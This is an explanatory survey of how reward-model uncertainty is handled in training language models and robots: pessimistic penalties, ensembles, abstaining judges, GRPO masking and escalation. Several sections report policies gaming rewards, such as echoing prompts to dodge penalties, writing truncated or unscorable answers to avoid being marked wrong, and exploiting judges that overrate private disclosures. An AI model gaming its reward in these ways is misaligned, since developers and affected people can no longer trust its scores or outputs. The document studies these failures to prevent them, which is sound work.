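| Vase in the robot's way | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase |
| Toy train moving on a track | Breaks the train to keep it in place | Avoids the train |
| Apples on trees, two in a basket | Does nothing | Harvests apples |
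| Train that needs a new battery | Lets the train run down | Replaces the battery |
| Vase far from Alice's path | Avoids the vase | Breaks the vase |

The penalty for change protects both vases, but it also stops the robot from doing things Alice wants. The inference method handles those cases but fails in the last one, because Alice never had a reason to walk near that vase, so the fact that it is intact is not evidence of her preferences. When the algorithm was not given her starting position, it considered paths that went past the vase and learned to avoid it. Shah and colleagues also point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so the method would not infer this preference. The method requires hand-coded features and a known model of how the world changes.

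The same reasoning might apply to workplace messages. If a company's past announcements almost never mention a diagnosis, the writers may have been leaving diagnoses out on purpose. But the omission is evidence of this only if they often knew of a diagnosis. If they seldom did, it is as uninformative as an intact vase that nobody walked past. The argument therefore gives a reason to be suspicious of changes that people could have made but didn't, and it offers little guidance on outcomes they could never have brought about.

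### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies pessimism to rewards that a designer writes by hand. In its example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she never considers it. If the robot later meets lava on the shortest route and follows its reward literally, it drives straight through.

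Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behavior)

where a higher β means a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. On maps without lava, every possible weight on lava leads to the same behavior. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about that weight, which keeps the full range of its prior, like the weight on private details.

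The robot then draws a sample of plausible rewards and plans for the worst of them. Suppose each step costs 0.1, and the sampled weights on lava are −2, 0 and 2. A shortcut crosses three squares of lava and saves six steps. Compared with the detour, it is worth −5.4, 0.6 or 6.6, depending on the weight. The average is 0.6, so a robot that maximized the average would take the shortcut, but this robot takes the detour because the shortcut could be worth −5.4.

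Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a harder version, in which the robot no longer has a feature that identifies lava and sees only 50 numbers for each square. The designer fits a linear reward to the numbers for dirt, grass and target squares. Lava produces combinations of numbers that never occurred in training, so rewards that fit the known terrain equally well assign it different values. Some of these values are low, so the robot, which plans for the worst case, avoids lava even though its designer never considered it. The task was much harder when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

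Worst-case planning needs a reference point. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions, and the designer fixes the reward of the second at zero under every candidate reward function. The robot will then choose the first only if its reward is higher under every candidate. Fixing the first at zero instead makes the second the action that has to meet this condition. In the message example, if the discreet draft is the reference, the assistant will disclose only if disclosure is better under every plausible reward function.

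Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points. If the reference is the starting state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Using the typical behavior from training as the reference worked best in their tests, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They acknowledge that the robot avoids good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold", along with bad ones, and expect it will need to ask the designer more questions.

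### Worst member, variance or whole distribution

With an ensemble of reward models, a developer can use the lowest member's score, subtract a multiple of the variance from the average, or use the whole distribution of scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

effective reward = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

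where the average runs over the members' scores. They imagine an adversary who can replace the ensemble's distribution of rewards with a worse one but must pay for the change, at a price of β per unit of KL divergence. When β is very large, the adversary changes nothing and the formula gives the plain average. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

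Suppose eight of ten reward models score an unfamiliar answer at 2, and the other two score it at −1. All ten score a familiar answer at 0.5. The table shows the unfamiliar answer's score under each rule.

| Rule | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Variance-penalized | 1.33 | 0.68 | −1.48 |
| Whole distribution | 1.32 | 0.43 | −0.60 |
| Worst member | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

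When β is 1, the variance rule chooses the unfamiliar answer, while the distributional rule chooses the familiar one. When β is 0.25, the variance-penalized score is lower than every member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify a value that low.

Averaging assumes that disagreement among ensemble members does not matter. The worst-member rule suits a developer who thinks the reward model could be almost arbitrarily wrong, but it uses only the lowest score and becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. With normally distributed scores, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of twenty is 1.87 below. Five members are therefore barely enough in the earlier case, where λ had to exceed 1.14.

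The variance rule assumes a roughly normal distribution and is more sensitive to false agreement than the standard deviation rule. In the earlier case, the weight on the variance must exceed 1.04 when u is 0.9, but 16 when u is wrongly estimated as 0.3. The distributional rule makes the fewest assumptions about shape, but a small ensemble gives only a rough picture of the distribution. With five members, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%, so Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default.

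They also suggest using the weight on the KL penalty as β, so that developers have nothing extra to tune. But they acknowledge that the two settings serve different purposes, and they report no experiments. Their analysis also includes a version of the formula with the signs reversed, which follows from a different way of treating uncertainty and raises the scores of uncertain answers. Pessimism therefore comes from assuming an adversary, or from the asymmetric harm that would make this assumption prudent, rather than from uncertainty alone.

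### A guarantee for direct preference optimization

Barla and colleagues apply the worst-member rule to DPO. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into several parts and trains a policy on each. It then gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies gives it, after a correction for each prompt. To do this, the system samples an answer from one policy and randomly keeps or rejects it. Leaving the correction aside, if that policy gives the answer a probability of 20% and the lowest probability from any policy is 2%, the system keeps the answer 10% of the time.

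They prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, PEPO falls short of any chosen comparison policy by no more than roughly

√(C × e^R × X × A² × log(1/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of comparisons, X is the number of prompts, A is the number of possible answers and R is the largest possible reward. C measures how well the data cover the comparison policy, which is the only policy the data have to cover. PEPO also does not require the probability of the original answers appearing in the data. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO did, but developers often train on answers from other companies' models, for which they cannot calculate this probability.

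The theorem assumes that prompts and answers come from finite lists, that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the parts share repeated comparisons evenly. For a single prompt with 1,000 possible answers, R = 5 and perfect coverage (C = 1), the bound falls below 1 only with more than about 150 million comparisons, even if we ignore the logarithms. The theorem also requires 59 policies for a 5% risk of failure.

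In the experiments, two or three policies were enough to stop over-optimization. Ordinary DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's leveled off. PEPO also beat two earlier pessimistic methods, χ²PO and DPO with added supervised fine-tuning. Its best win rate was 76.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 70.7% and 69.7%, and 87.2% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, compared with 82.8% and 72.4%. These results are encouraging, but Barla and colleagues obtained them with a faster, token-by-token approximation of their sampling method, and their theorem does not cover that version.

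### What the early ensemble tests found

Results from 2023 suggested that penalties were very effective. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, and in some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

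They then selected answers from up to 12,500 candidates. With noisy labels, the true reward eventually fell when they used the ensemble's average score, but not when they used its lowest score or subtracted the variance from the average. All three ensemble rules improved final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 75% with noisy labels.

In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced over-optimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered quality. Training against the ensemble's average reward nearly tripled the variance among the reward models with clean labels and increased it about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the variance grew by only about 20% under the variance penalty, which kept the policy to outputs that the reward models scored similarly.

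Eisenstein and colleagues found smaller benefits with real human preferences. Averaging the ensemble members' scores usually worked about as well as any conservative rule, and making the members more diverse helped more than making the rule more conservative. On summarization, best-of-n selection with one reward model produced summaries that beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. Averaging an ensemble's scores raised this to 87.3% when its members came from one pretraining run, and to 90% when they came from five.

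A penalty based on disagreement can do little about an error that all members of the ensemble share. For example, a policy trained to write factually consistent summaries wrote shorter ones and left out numbers, and every member of the ensemble rewarded this. A policy trained on human preferences wrote summaries that copied more from the source text.

Coste and colleagues trained all their proxy reward models on labels from an artificial rater. The difference between the two studies suggests that penalties work better against errors that vary between training runs than against errors the reward models share.

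### When a typical answer beats a high-scoring one

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a penalty based on unfamiliarity. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network should predict less accurately on unusual answers, so its squared prediction error serves as u. The typical answers were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to training questions from the GSM8K mathematics set. The same model wrote the candidates.

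They then selected from up to 512 candidates using the reward model's score, the penalty or a mixture of the two. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the best result over all numbers of candidates in parentheses.

| Test set | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 (79.3) | 80.3 (81.3) | 81.1 (82.6) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 (11.5) | 11.9 (13.6) | 10.1 (12.3) |
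| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 (17.3) | 22.1 (22.9) | 11.0 (18.5) |

With 512 candidates, adding the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Part of the gain comes from comparing the methods at 512 candidates, where the reward model alone does worst. On GSM8K, a developer could have reached 79.3% without a penalty by somehow knowing the best number of candidates.

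Using the penalty alone means picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's score. This did best on two of the three test sets. On BIG-Bench Hard it reached 22.1%, and adding the learned reward halved that. The score was misleading on that test set, and the penalty helped mainly by reducing the score's influence. On GSM8K, adding the learned reward improved the penalty's result by only 0.8 points.

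Typicality can be a good guide when a question has one correct answer that the model often finds. It also favors the expected format. In one of the study's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong and improperly formatted answer first out of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. A short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. Format may explain much of the improvement on BIG-Bench Hard, because 1.7% is below what guessing would achieve on many multiple-choice questions.

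The penalty did depend on the reward model in another way, through the model's features. On GSM8K, the best mixture, with 80% of the weight on the penalty, reached 81.0%, but it reached only 74.9% when the network learned to predict random features instead. Predicting the reward model's features more accurately did not improve the penalty, because the network then also predicted them well for unusual answers.

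Yu, Wu and Block expect their results to carry over to safety and alignment, but they tested one 3-billion-parameter model on questions with checkable answers. A workplace message has no correct answer to check against, and the most typical message may not be the best. Like Miao and colleagues' distance measure, the penalty would miss private details that the policy often discloses.

### What conservatism costs

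A penalty suppresses good answers along with bad ones. Suppose the scores in the earlier case have independent normal errors. If we take the scores at face value, the unfamiliar answer has an 81% chance of being better than the familiar one. After the correction for overestimates, the chance is still 52%, yet the penalty rejects the unfamiliar answer whenever λ is above 1.14. In a condolence note, for example, an unusual memory of the person who died could be the best line, but the penalty would favor a stock phrase.

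The loss can also perpetuate itself, because if the policy stops writing unusual notes, raters never see them and the reward model stays uncertain about them. Developers can prevent this by collecting labels on outcomes that the penalty suppresses.

Policies can exploit penalties as well as rewards. *RLNVR* (2025), a paper on training language models with unverified feedback, describes a system whose hand-set penalties for repetition, echoing and other faults together outweighed the positive rewards, which were typically between 0.1 and 0.8. The model responded by echoing its prompt and then any familiar text, despite the penalty for echoing. The developers restored the balance by cutting the penalties by 60% to 75%. A large λ creates a similar incentive when the penalty is for uncertainty, because familiar text has a low u whether or not it is useful.

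An optimizer will also favor answers whose uncertainty the developer has underestimated. When λ is 8, underestimating u by 0.1 raises an answer's penalized reward by 0.8 points. The accuracy of u therefore matters more when the penalty is stricter.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that conservative training can make later over-optimization worse. Conservative here means staying close to a reference model, not penalizing uncertain rewards. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three levels of β, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference. They trained each version further against the average of three small reward models and checked its accuracy on GSM8K. They measured damage by adding up the periods when the learned reward outpaced accuracy. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, from the lowest β to the highest.

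Three settings are too few to establish a trend. Three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six, so the reported significance level below 0.05 cannot come from this ranking. The second stage of training also used a KL penalty that depended on β, so the settings differed in more than their offline training. The damage measure is also unstable because it divides each reward by its starting value. In one run it reached about −3 million, probably because a starting value was close to zero.

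The evidence for the proposed explanation is weaker. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the policy's answers less varied, which moves them away from the reward models' training data and makes the reward models less certain. But entropy, their measure of variety, stayed at about 0.81 to 0.82 across all three levels of β. The answers moved closer to the training data as β rose, and the proof in the appendix shows entropy rising with β, although it is meant to support the opposite claim. Disagreement among the reward models did increase, from 1.80 to 2.09, but the experiment does not show why. A fairer test would vary only the offline β, keep the later training identical, and repeat each setting several times.

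## Reward models that decline to score

A reward model can return no score for the draft that mentions Dana's chemotherapy, rather than a lower one. Developers then have to decide when the model should do this and what the policy should learn from an unscored answer.

### Chow's rejection rule

The standard rule weighs the cost of an error against the cost of abstaining. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces it to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, a right one costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If a verdict has a probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average, so the model should abstain when

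1 − p > c

If the penalty for asking a person is a fifth of the penalty for an error, c is 0.2 and the model chooses an answer only when p is at least 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this requires a reward gap of at least 1.39. The rewards for the two drafts about Dana differ by only 0.1, so the higher-scoring draft has a 52% chance of being preferred and the model abstains. If c is 0.5 or more, the model never abstains, because even a guess between two answers is right half the time.

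The rule gives the best decisions only if p is accurate. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued, according to Mao, that a threshold on a model's own confidence is generally suboptimal unless the model is already the best possible classifier. They proposed training a separate function to decide when to abstain. But that function also needs labels, and p is least reliable where labels are missing.

### Ambiguous pairs and unfamiliar pairs

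Chow's rule rejects ambiguous pairs, in which neither answer is clearly better. Developers need a second threshold, on epistemic uncertainty, to reject unfamiliar pairs. In the table below, a pair counts as ambiguous if p is under 0.8 and unfamiliar if the standard deviation of the reward gap is over 0.5.

| Difference between the drafts | Estimated gap | Standard deviation | p | Ambiguous? | Unfamiliar? |
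|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gets the date wrong | 3 | 0.2 | 95% | No | No |
| One more contraction | 0 | 0.2 | 50% | Yes | No |
| One more private detail | 0 | 1 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| One more private detail and a much clearer explanation | 2 | 1 | 88% | No | Yes |

Asking more raters about the contraction would waste their time, because 100 comparisons have already shown an even split. The model can output a tie, and training can treat the two drafts as equal. The private detail does need labels, because no rater has ever judged a difference in disclosure. Chow's rule alone would still accept the pair in the last row.

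### A guarantee for selective judging

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how a judge that may abstain can come with a guarantee. Their judges are language models that compare two answers. The user chooses a tolerated error rate α and a risk of failure δ, and the method ensures with probability at least 1 − δ that

P(judge agrees with people, given that it does not abstain) ≥ 1 − α

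The method needs a calibration set, a few hundred pairs that people have labeled. It starts with a confidence threshold near 1 and lowers it in steps. At each step it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above the threshold and calculates an upper bound, with confidence 1 − δ, on the true disagreement rate. It stops before the bound exceeds α. Suppose α and δ are both 0.1 and 100 calibration pairs lie above the threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on five of them, the bound is 9.1% and the threshold is acceptable, but if it disagrees on six, the bound is 10.3% and the threshold has to stay higher.

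Jung and colleagues also chain several judges together. A cheap model judges each pair first, and a more expensive one takes over if the cheap model's confidence is too low. If no model is confident enough, the system abstains. The table shows how often each approach reached its target over 1,000 random splits of the data. "Coverage" is the share of pairs that received a verdict.

| Method | Chatbot conversations, 85% target: coverage | Target met | Reddit summaries, 90% target: coverage | Target met |
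|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set without a confidence bound | 60.9% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chain of three judges with the guarantee | 63.2% | 91.0% | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Without the confidence bound, the threshold fails about half the time, because the error rate on the calibration set is as likely to be below the true rate as above it. For an 80% target on the chatbot data, a version of the chain that prompted each judge once covered 77.6% of pairs at 21.5% of the cost of using GPT-4 for all of them.

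Jung and colleagues estimate the judge's confidence by giving it examples of human choices, repeating this with different sets of examples to simulate different annotators, and averaging the results. This seems to detect mainly ambiguity. People agreed less on pairs where the judges abstained, with an average of 81.5% siding with the majority, compared with 90.2% on pairs that received a verdict. If every simulated annotator preferred a fuller explanation, the judge could be very confident in choosing the draft that mentions chemotherapy without any evidence of what people think of the disclosure.

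### Why the guarantee weakens during training

The guarantee assumes that the calibration pairs come from the same distribution as the pairs the judge evaluates later. Training a policy against the judge breaks this assumption, because the policy learns to produce more of the answers that the judge overrates.

Suppose 95% of the pairs above the threshold are ordinary, and the judge agrees with people on 95% of those. In the other 5%, one draft uses a private detail to sound more complete, and the judge agrees with people only 10% of the time. Overall agreement is 91%, which meets a 90% target. If training raises the share of such pairs to 50%, agreement falls to 53%, although the judge and its threshold have not changed. Best-of-N selection can cause the same problem without any training. Even before either changes the mix of pairs, a guarantee about average agreement gives little information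 about agreement on a rare kind of answer.

Jung and colleagues did test a milder change, using chatbots that nobody had trained to score well with this judge. They calibrated on conversations with one set of these chatbots and tested on conversations with others. With an 85% target, the method still succeeded in 91% of splits, but coverage fell to 55.4%.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) examines a related failure in recommender systems, online shopping and hospital triage. Raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than everything above it. Over-optimization could create such a band by filling the top of the range with answers that the reward model overrates.

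In Doku's experiments, abstaining improved accuracy almost steadily when the uncertainty came from missing data, such as films with few ratings. It was less reliable when conditions had changed. On film ratings split by date, abstaining based on the number of past ratings produced as many drops in accuracy as abstaining at random. Using ensemble disagreement or the recency of the data instead reduced the drops from three to one or two. Likewise, having many labels on last year's drafts may be a poor reason to trust the score of a draft from this year's policy. Developers can restore the guarantee for the current policy by labeling a fresh random sample of its answers and recalibrating, but they have to repeat this as training continues.

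### What "no score" does inside a training run

A judge used only to evaluate chatbots can leave some answers unscored. A training algorithm has to update the policy, so it needs a rule for handling unscored answers.

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each with the rest. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance and university researchers, gives the formula for an answer's advantage:

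advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the reward model scores three of four answers and declines to score the fourth. In a strong group the three scores are 1, 1 and 0, and in a weak group they are −1, −1 and −0.5. The table shows the advantage of the unscored answer under five rules.

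| Rule for the unscored answer | Strong group | Weak group |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | −1.00 | +1.51 |
| Mask it (set its advantage to zero) | 0 | 0 |
| Give it the average of the scored answers | 0 | 0 |
| Give it a floor of −1 | −1.51 | −0.58 |
| Escalate it to another judge | Depends on the verdict | Depends on the verdict |

When a reward model declines to score an answer, counting the missing score as zero discourages that answer if the others in its group score above zero, and strongly encourages it if they score well below zero. The policy would therefore learn to write unscorable answers to the prompts it handles worst.

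The group average has almost the same effect as masking, except that the extra middling score shrinks the standard deviation, which makes the other three advantages about 15% larger. A floor discourages unscored answers in both groups, although in the weak group it discourages them no more than the two answers that scored −1. This very strict form of pessimism would suppress a good but unusual condolence note along with the disclosure.

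Masking removes the direct update on the unscored answer, but training can still affect that answer indirectly. As with DPO, making the scored answers less likely makes others more likely. The effect depends largely on whether the masked answer still counts in the group average. If it counts as zero, the scored answers in the strong group get advantages of 1, 1 and −1, which sum to +1, so training tends to move probability toward scored answers. In the weak group the advantages sum to about −1.5, and training tends to move probability away from scored answers. If developers leave the masked answer out of the average, the other advantages sum to zero. Updates on the scored answers can still change how often the policy discloses private details, because all its answers share the same parameters.

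### A fixed score as a price

Any fixed score for unscored answers also acts as a price, because a policy can earn it by writing something the reward model will not judge. Research on chatbots that may answer "I don't know" shows how such a price works, although there it is the policy that abstains. *TIAR* (2026) analyzes a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering is then worth

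p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, so the chatbot does better to abstain whenever p is below 0.5. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.4 would move the threshold to 0.7. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a fixed reward in this way, as a setting that controls how often a model abstains. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes an alternative, which computes the advantage of abstaining dynamically instead of normalizing a fixed zero.

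Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behavior. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on school mathematics problems. At first, 70% of the answers it gave were correct, so if a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward for answering is 0.70 at the start. When "I don't know" earned less than answering, every run ended with the model answering more than 20% of problems. When abstaining earned sufficiently more, every run ended with the model answering 20% or fewer. Near the threshold, a run could recover if the model's accuracy rose before it stopped answering.

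A reward model with a fixed default score could have the same effect. If the default is higher than what the policy usually gets for scored answers, the policy may drift toward answers that the reward model declines to score. The drift might be slower because a policy would first have to learn what makes an answer unscorable, whereas a chatbot can easily abstain.

### Experiments with truncated answers

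The most direct evidence on masking comes from reasoning models. Developers limit answer length during training, and an answer that reaches the limit is cut off before it gives a result. Developers usually score such an answer as wrong, although its reasoning may have been sound.

*DAPO* masked these answers instead. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose model, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The model scored 30% with ordinary GRPO and 36% with masking, which also made training more stable. A further change raised the score to 38%, and a mild length penalty then raised it to 41%. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. Even though masking had helped, the penalty gave the policy a reason to avoid answers long enough to go unscored. The researchers added the techniques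 one at a time in a fixed order, so the size of each gain may depend on what came before it.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reaches a less favorable conclusion. The limit was about 8,000 tokens, and in the training of one Skywork model about 40% of answers hit it at the start. When truncated answers score zero, the policy's average reward is

share of answers completed × accuracy of completed answers

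so the policy can raise its reward by finishing more often or by reasoning better. Without masking, early progress came mainly from finishing more often, while the accuracy of completed answers fell sharply for about 100 steps before starting to recover.

The researchers compared this with two kinds of masking on a 7-billion-parameter model. Full masking, which left truncated answers out of the group average, made completed answers more accurate, as they had hoped. But the share of truncated answers rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell, which they describe as a form of reward hacking. When truncated answers still counted in the average, the results fell between those of full masking and no masking. This fits the arithmetic above, because a zero in the average gives the completed answers a net positive push.

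Neither kind of masking improved accuracy when the researchers later tested the models with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The unmasked model was equally accurate and wrote shorter answers, and the final Skywork recipe uses no mask.

The two projects differ in their starting models, length limits and reward scales, so it is hard to say why masking helped in one and not the other. One plausible reason is how easily the policy can produce unscored answers. Masking removes noise when such answers are rare accidents, but if the policy can produce them at will, masking gives it a way to avoid being marked wrong. Private details are easy to add to a draft, so the Skywork result is the more worrying precedent. The analogy is imperfect because people might well like an unlabeled draft, whereas a truncated answer is of little use to anyone, so penalizing it does little harm.

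### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

In escalation, a stronger model supplies the score that the reward model declines to give. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 human comparisons. For each pair of answers, it predicts the reward gap and estimates its epistemic uncertainty about that gap, using much the same formula as the Bayesian linear head. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, which can choose either answer or call a tie.

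Xu and colleagues deliberately ignore aleatoric uncertainty when choosing which pairs to send to a stronger judge. The judge may help with an unfamiliar pair, but it has little to add if people are evenly split. On two reward model benchmarks, the researchers compared their method with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time for uncertain pairs |
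|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

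On RM-Bench, sending uncertain pairs to the judge improved accuracy 1.5 to 1.8 times as much per call as sending random pairs. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but they still improved accuracy more for the time spent. On RewardBench, judging 719 uncertain pairs took 540 seconds and brought accuracy to 90.6%, while judging 1,270 random pairs took 541 seconds and brought it to 89.1%.

The safety questions on RewardBench are an exception. With 42.5% of all pairs sent to the judge, accuracy on these questions was 90.0% when the pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 91.6% when they were chosen at random. Perhaps the reward model was confident about many of its mistakes there, so choosing by uncertainty would have missed them. On RM-Bench's safety questions, choosing by uncertainty did slightly better than choosing at random, so the evidence is mixed.

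Gains for the trained policy were much smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts, with four answers to each. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to difficult requests, the policy won 28.1% of the time with the reward model alone. It won 29.8% when the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, and 28.5% when a similar number of randomly chosen pairs did. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the corresponding length-corrected win rates were 25.4%, 26.5% and 26.0%. On MT-Bench, a third benchmark, sending DeepSeek-R1 only 6.4% of pairs, chosen at random, did as well as the best uncertainty-based setting.

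Developers also choose how much weight to give an escalated verdict. Xu and colleagues treat the judge's choice as nearly certain and convert it to a reward gap. If that means 99% certainty, the gap is 4.6, far larger than most gaps between two ordinary drafts, so the verdict could dominate the update for that prompt.

A strong judge also supplies its own preference, which may differ from people's. DeepSeek-R1 is much better than the reward model at mathematics and code, where RM-Bench shows the largest gains. Whether a colleague would mind a message about her chemotherapy is a different kind of question. The small language models that Tamber and colleagues tested predicted people's disclosure choices at near chance until they were trained on human labels. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators and adding their answers to the preference data, but they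 did not test this.

### Asking before changing anything

Some planners treat a missing preference as a reason to leave things alone until the user gives permission. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch in a room with a carpet, boxes and doors. Its reward covers only the task and doesn't specify which side effects the user would mind. The robot starts from the best plan with no side effects and changes a feature of the room only if the user has explicitly permitted it.

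The robot uses minimax regret, which means it asks the question that leaves the smallest regret in the worst case. Regret is the gap between what its plan achieves and what it could have achieved had it known which changes were allowed. Suppose going around the carpet is worth 4, crossing it is worth 6, and crossing it and moving a box is worth 7.

| Question | Largest regret if the user says yes | Largest regret if the user says no |
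|---|---|---|
| May I cross the carpet? | 7 − 6 = 1 | 0 |
| May I move the box? | 7 − 4 = 3 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

The robot should ask about the carpet. Permission to move the box is useless on its own, because the robot would still have to avoid the carpet.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses the same quantity to decide when to stop asking. Once the robot is allowed to cross the carpet, asking about the box can gain it at most 1 more, which may not be worth interrupting the user. In the paper's experiments, plans that minimized the largest regret came much closer to the best possible result than plans that maximized the worst-case reward. Worst-case planning is based only on how bad an outcome could be, while regret also includes what the robot gives up by being cautious.

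A simple penalty for change would keep the robot off the carpet even if the user did not care about it. Asking the user avoids this problem. Sometimes every plan has at least one side effect that the user might object to. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* gives an algorithm for that case, which aims to ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

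The approach needs a list of features that the robot can track and ask about. A messaging assistant would have to recognize "discloses a colleague's health" as a separate feature before it could hold that feature fixed. It would also have to ask the right person, since the manager who requested the message may permit something Dana would not.

### Seeking out uncertain outcomes

A developer who wants labels has the opposite incentive from a cautious planner, because an unfamiliar outcome is where a label teaches the most. One approach adds the uncertainty to the score instead of subtracting it:

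exploration score = r + λu

With λ = 1, each private detail in a draft adds 1 point and each contraction adds 0.2, so raters see drafts with private details first. This is a sensible use of their time, because one more comparison reduces the standard deviation of the weight on private details from 1 to about 0.89 but leaves the one for contractions near 0.20. A method that chose pairs by how close p is to 50% would treat the two as equally informative and use half its labels on a known tie. The benefit depends on a good estimate of u, and in Gleave and Irving's test a weak estimate did no better than random selection.

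During data collection, the company can write drafts about invented colleagues and show them only to raters. A bad draft then wastes a few seconds of a rater's time. After deployment, the same bonus would reward the assistant for sending Dana's diagnosis to her team.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) explains why this matters for robots. Many exploration methods favor states the system has rarely visited. Their guarantees rely on ergodicity, the assumption that the system can eventually get from any state to any other. Most physical systems would break before they had explored much. A broken robot cannot go back and try something else, and a disclosure is just as hard to undo.

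Exploration in deployment may not even produce the missing label. Most users ignore the feedback buttons, and Dana never sees them. If no judgment comes back, u does not fall, and the assistant keeps its incentive to disclose. In data collection, by contrast, the bonus shrinks as raters answer. After they choose the discreet draft in nine of ten comparisons, a private detail lowers the exploration score by 0.64 points, and the assistant no longer has a reason to include one.
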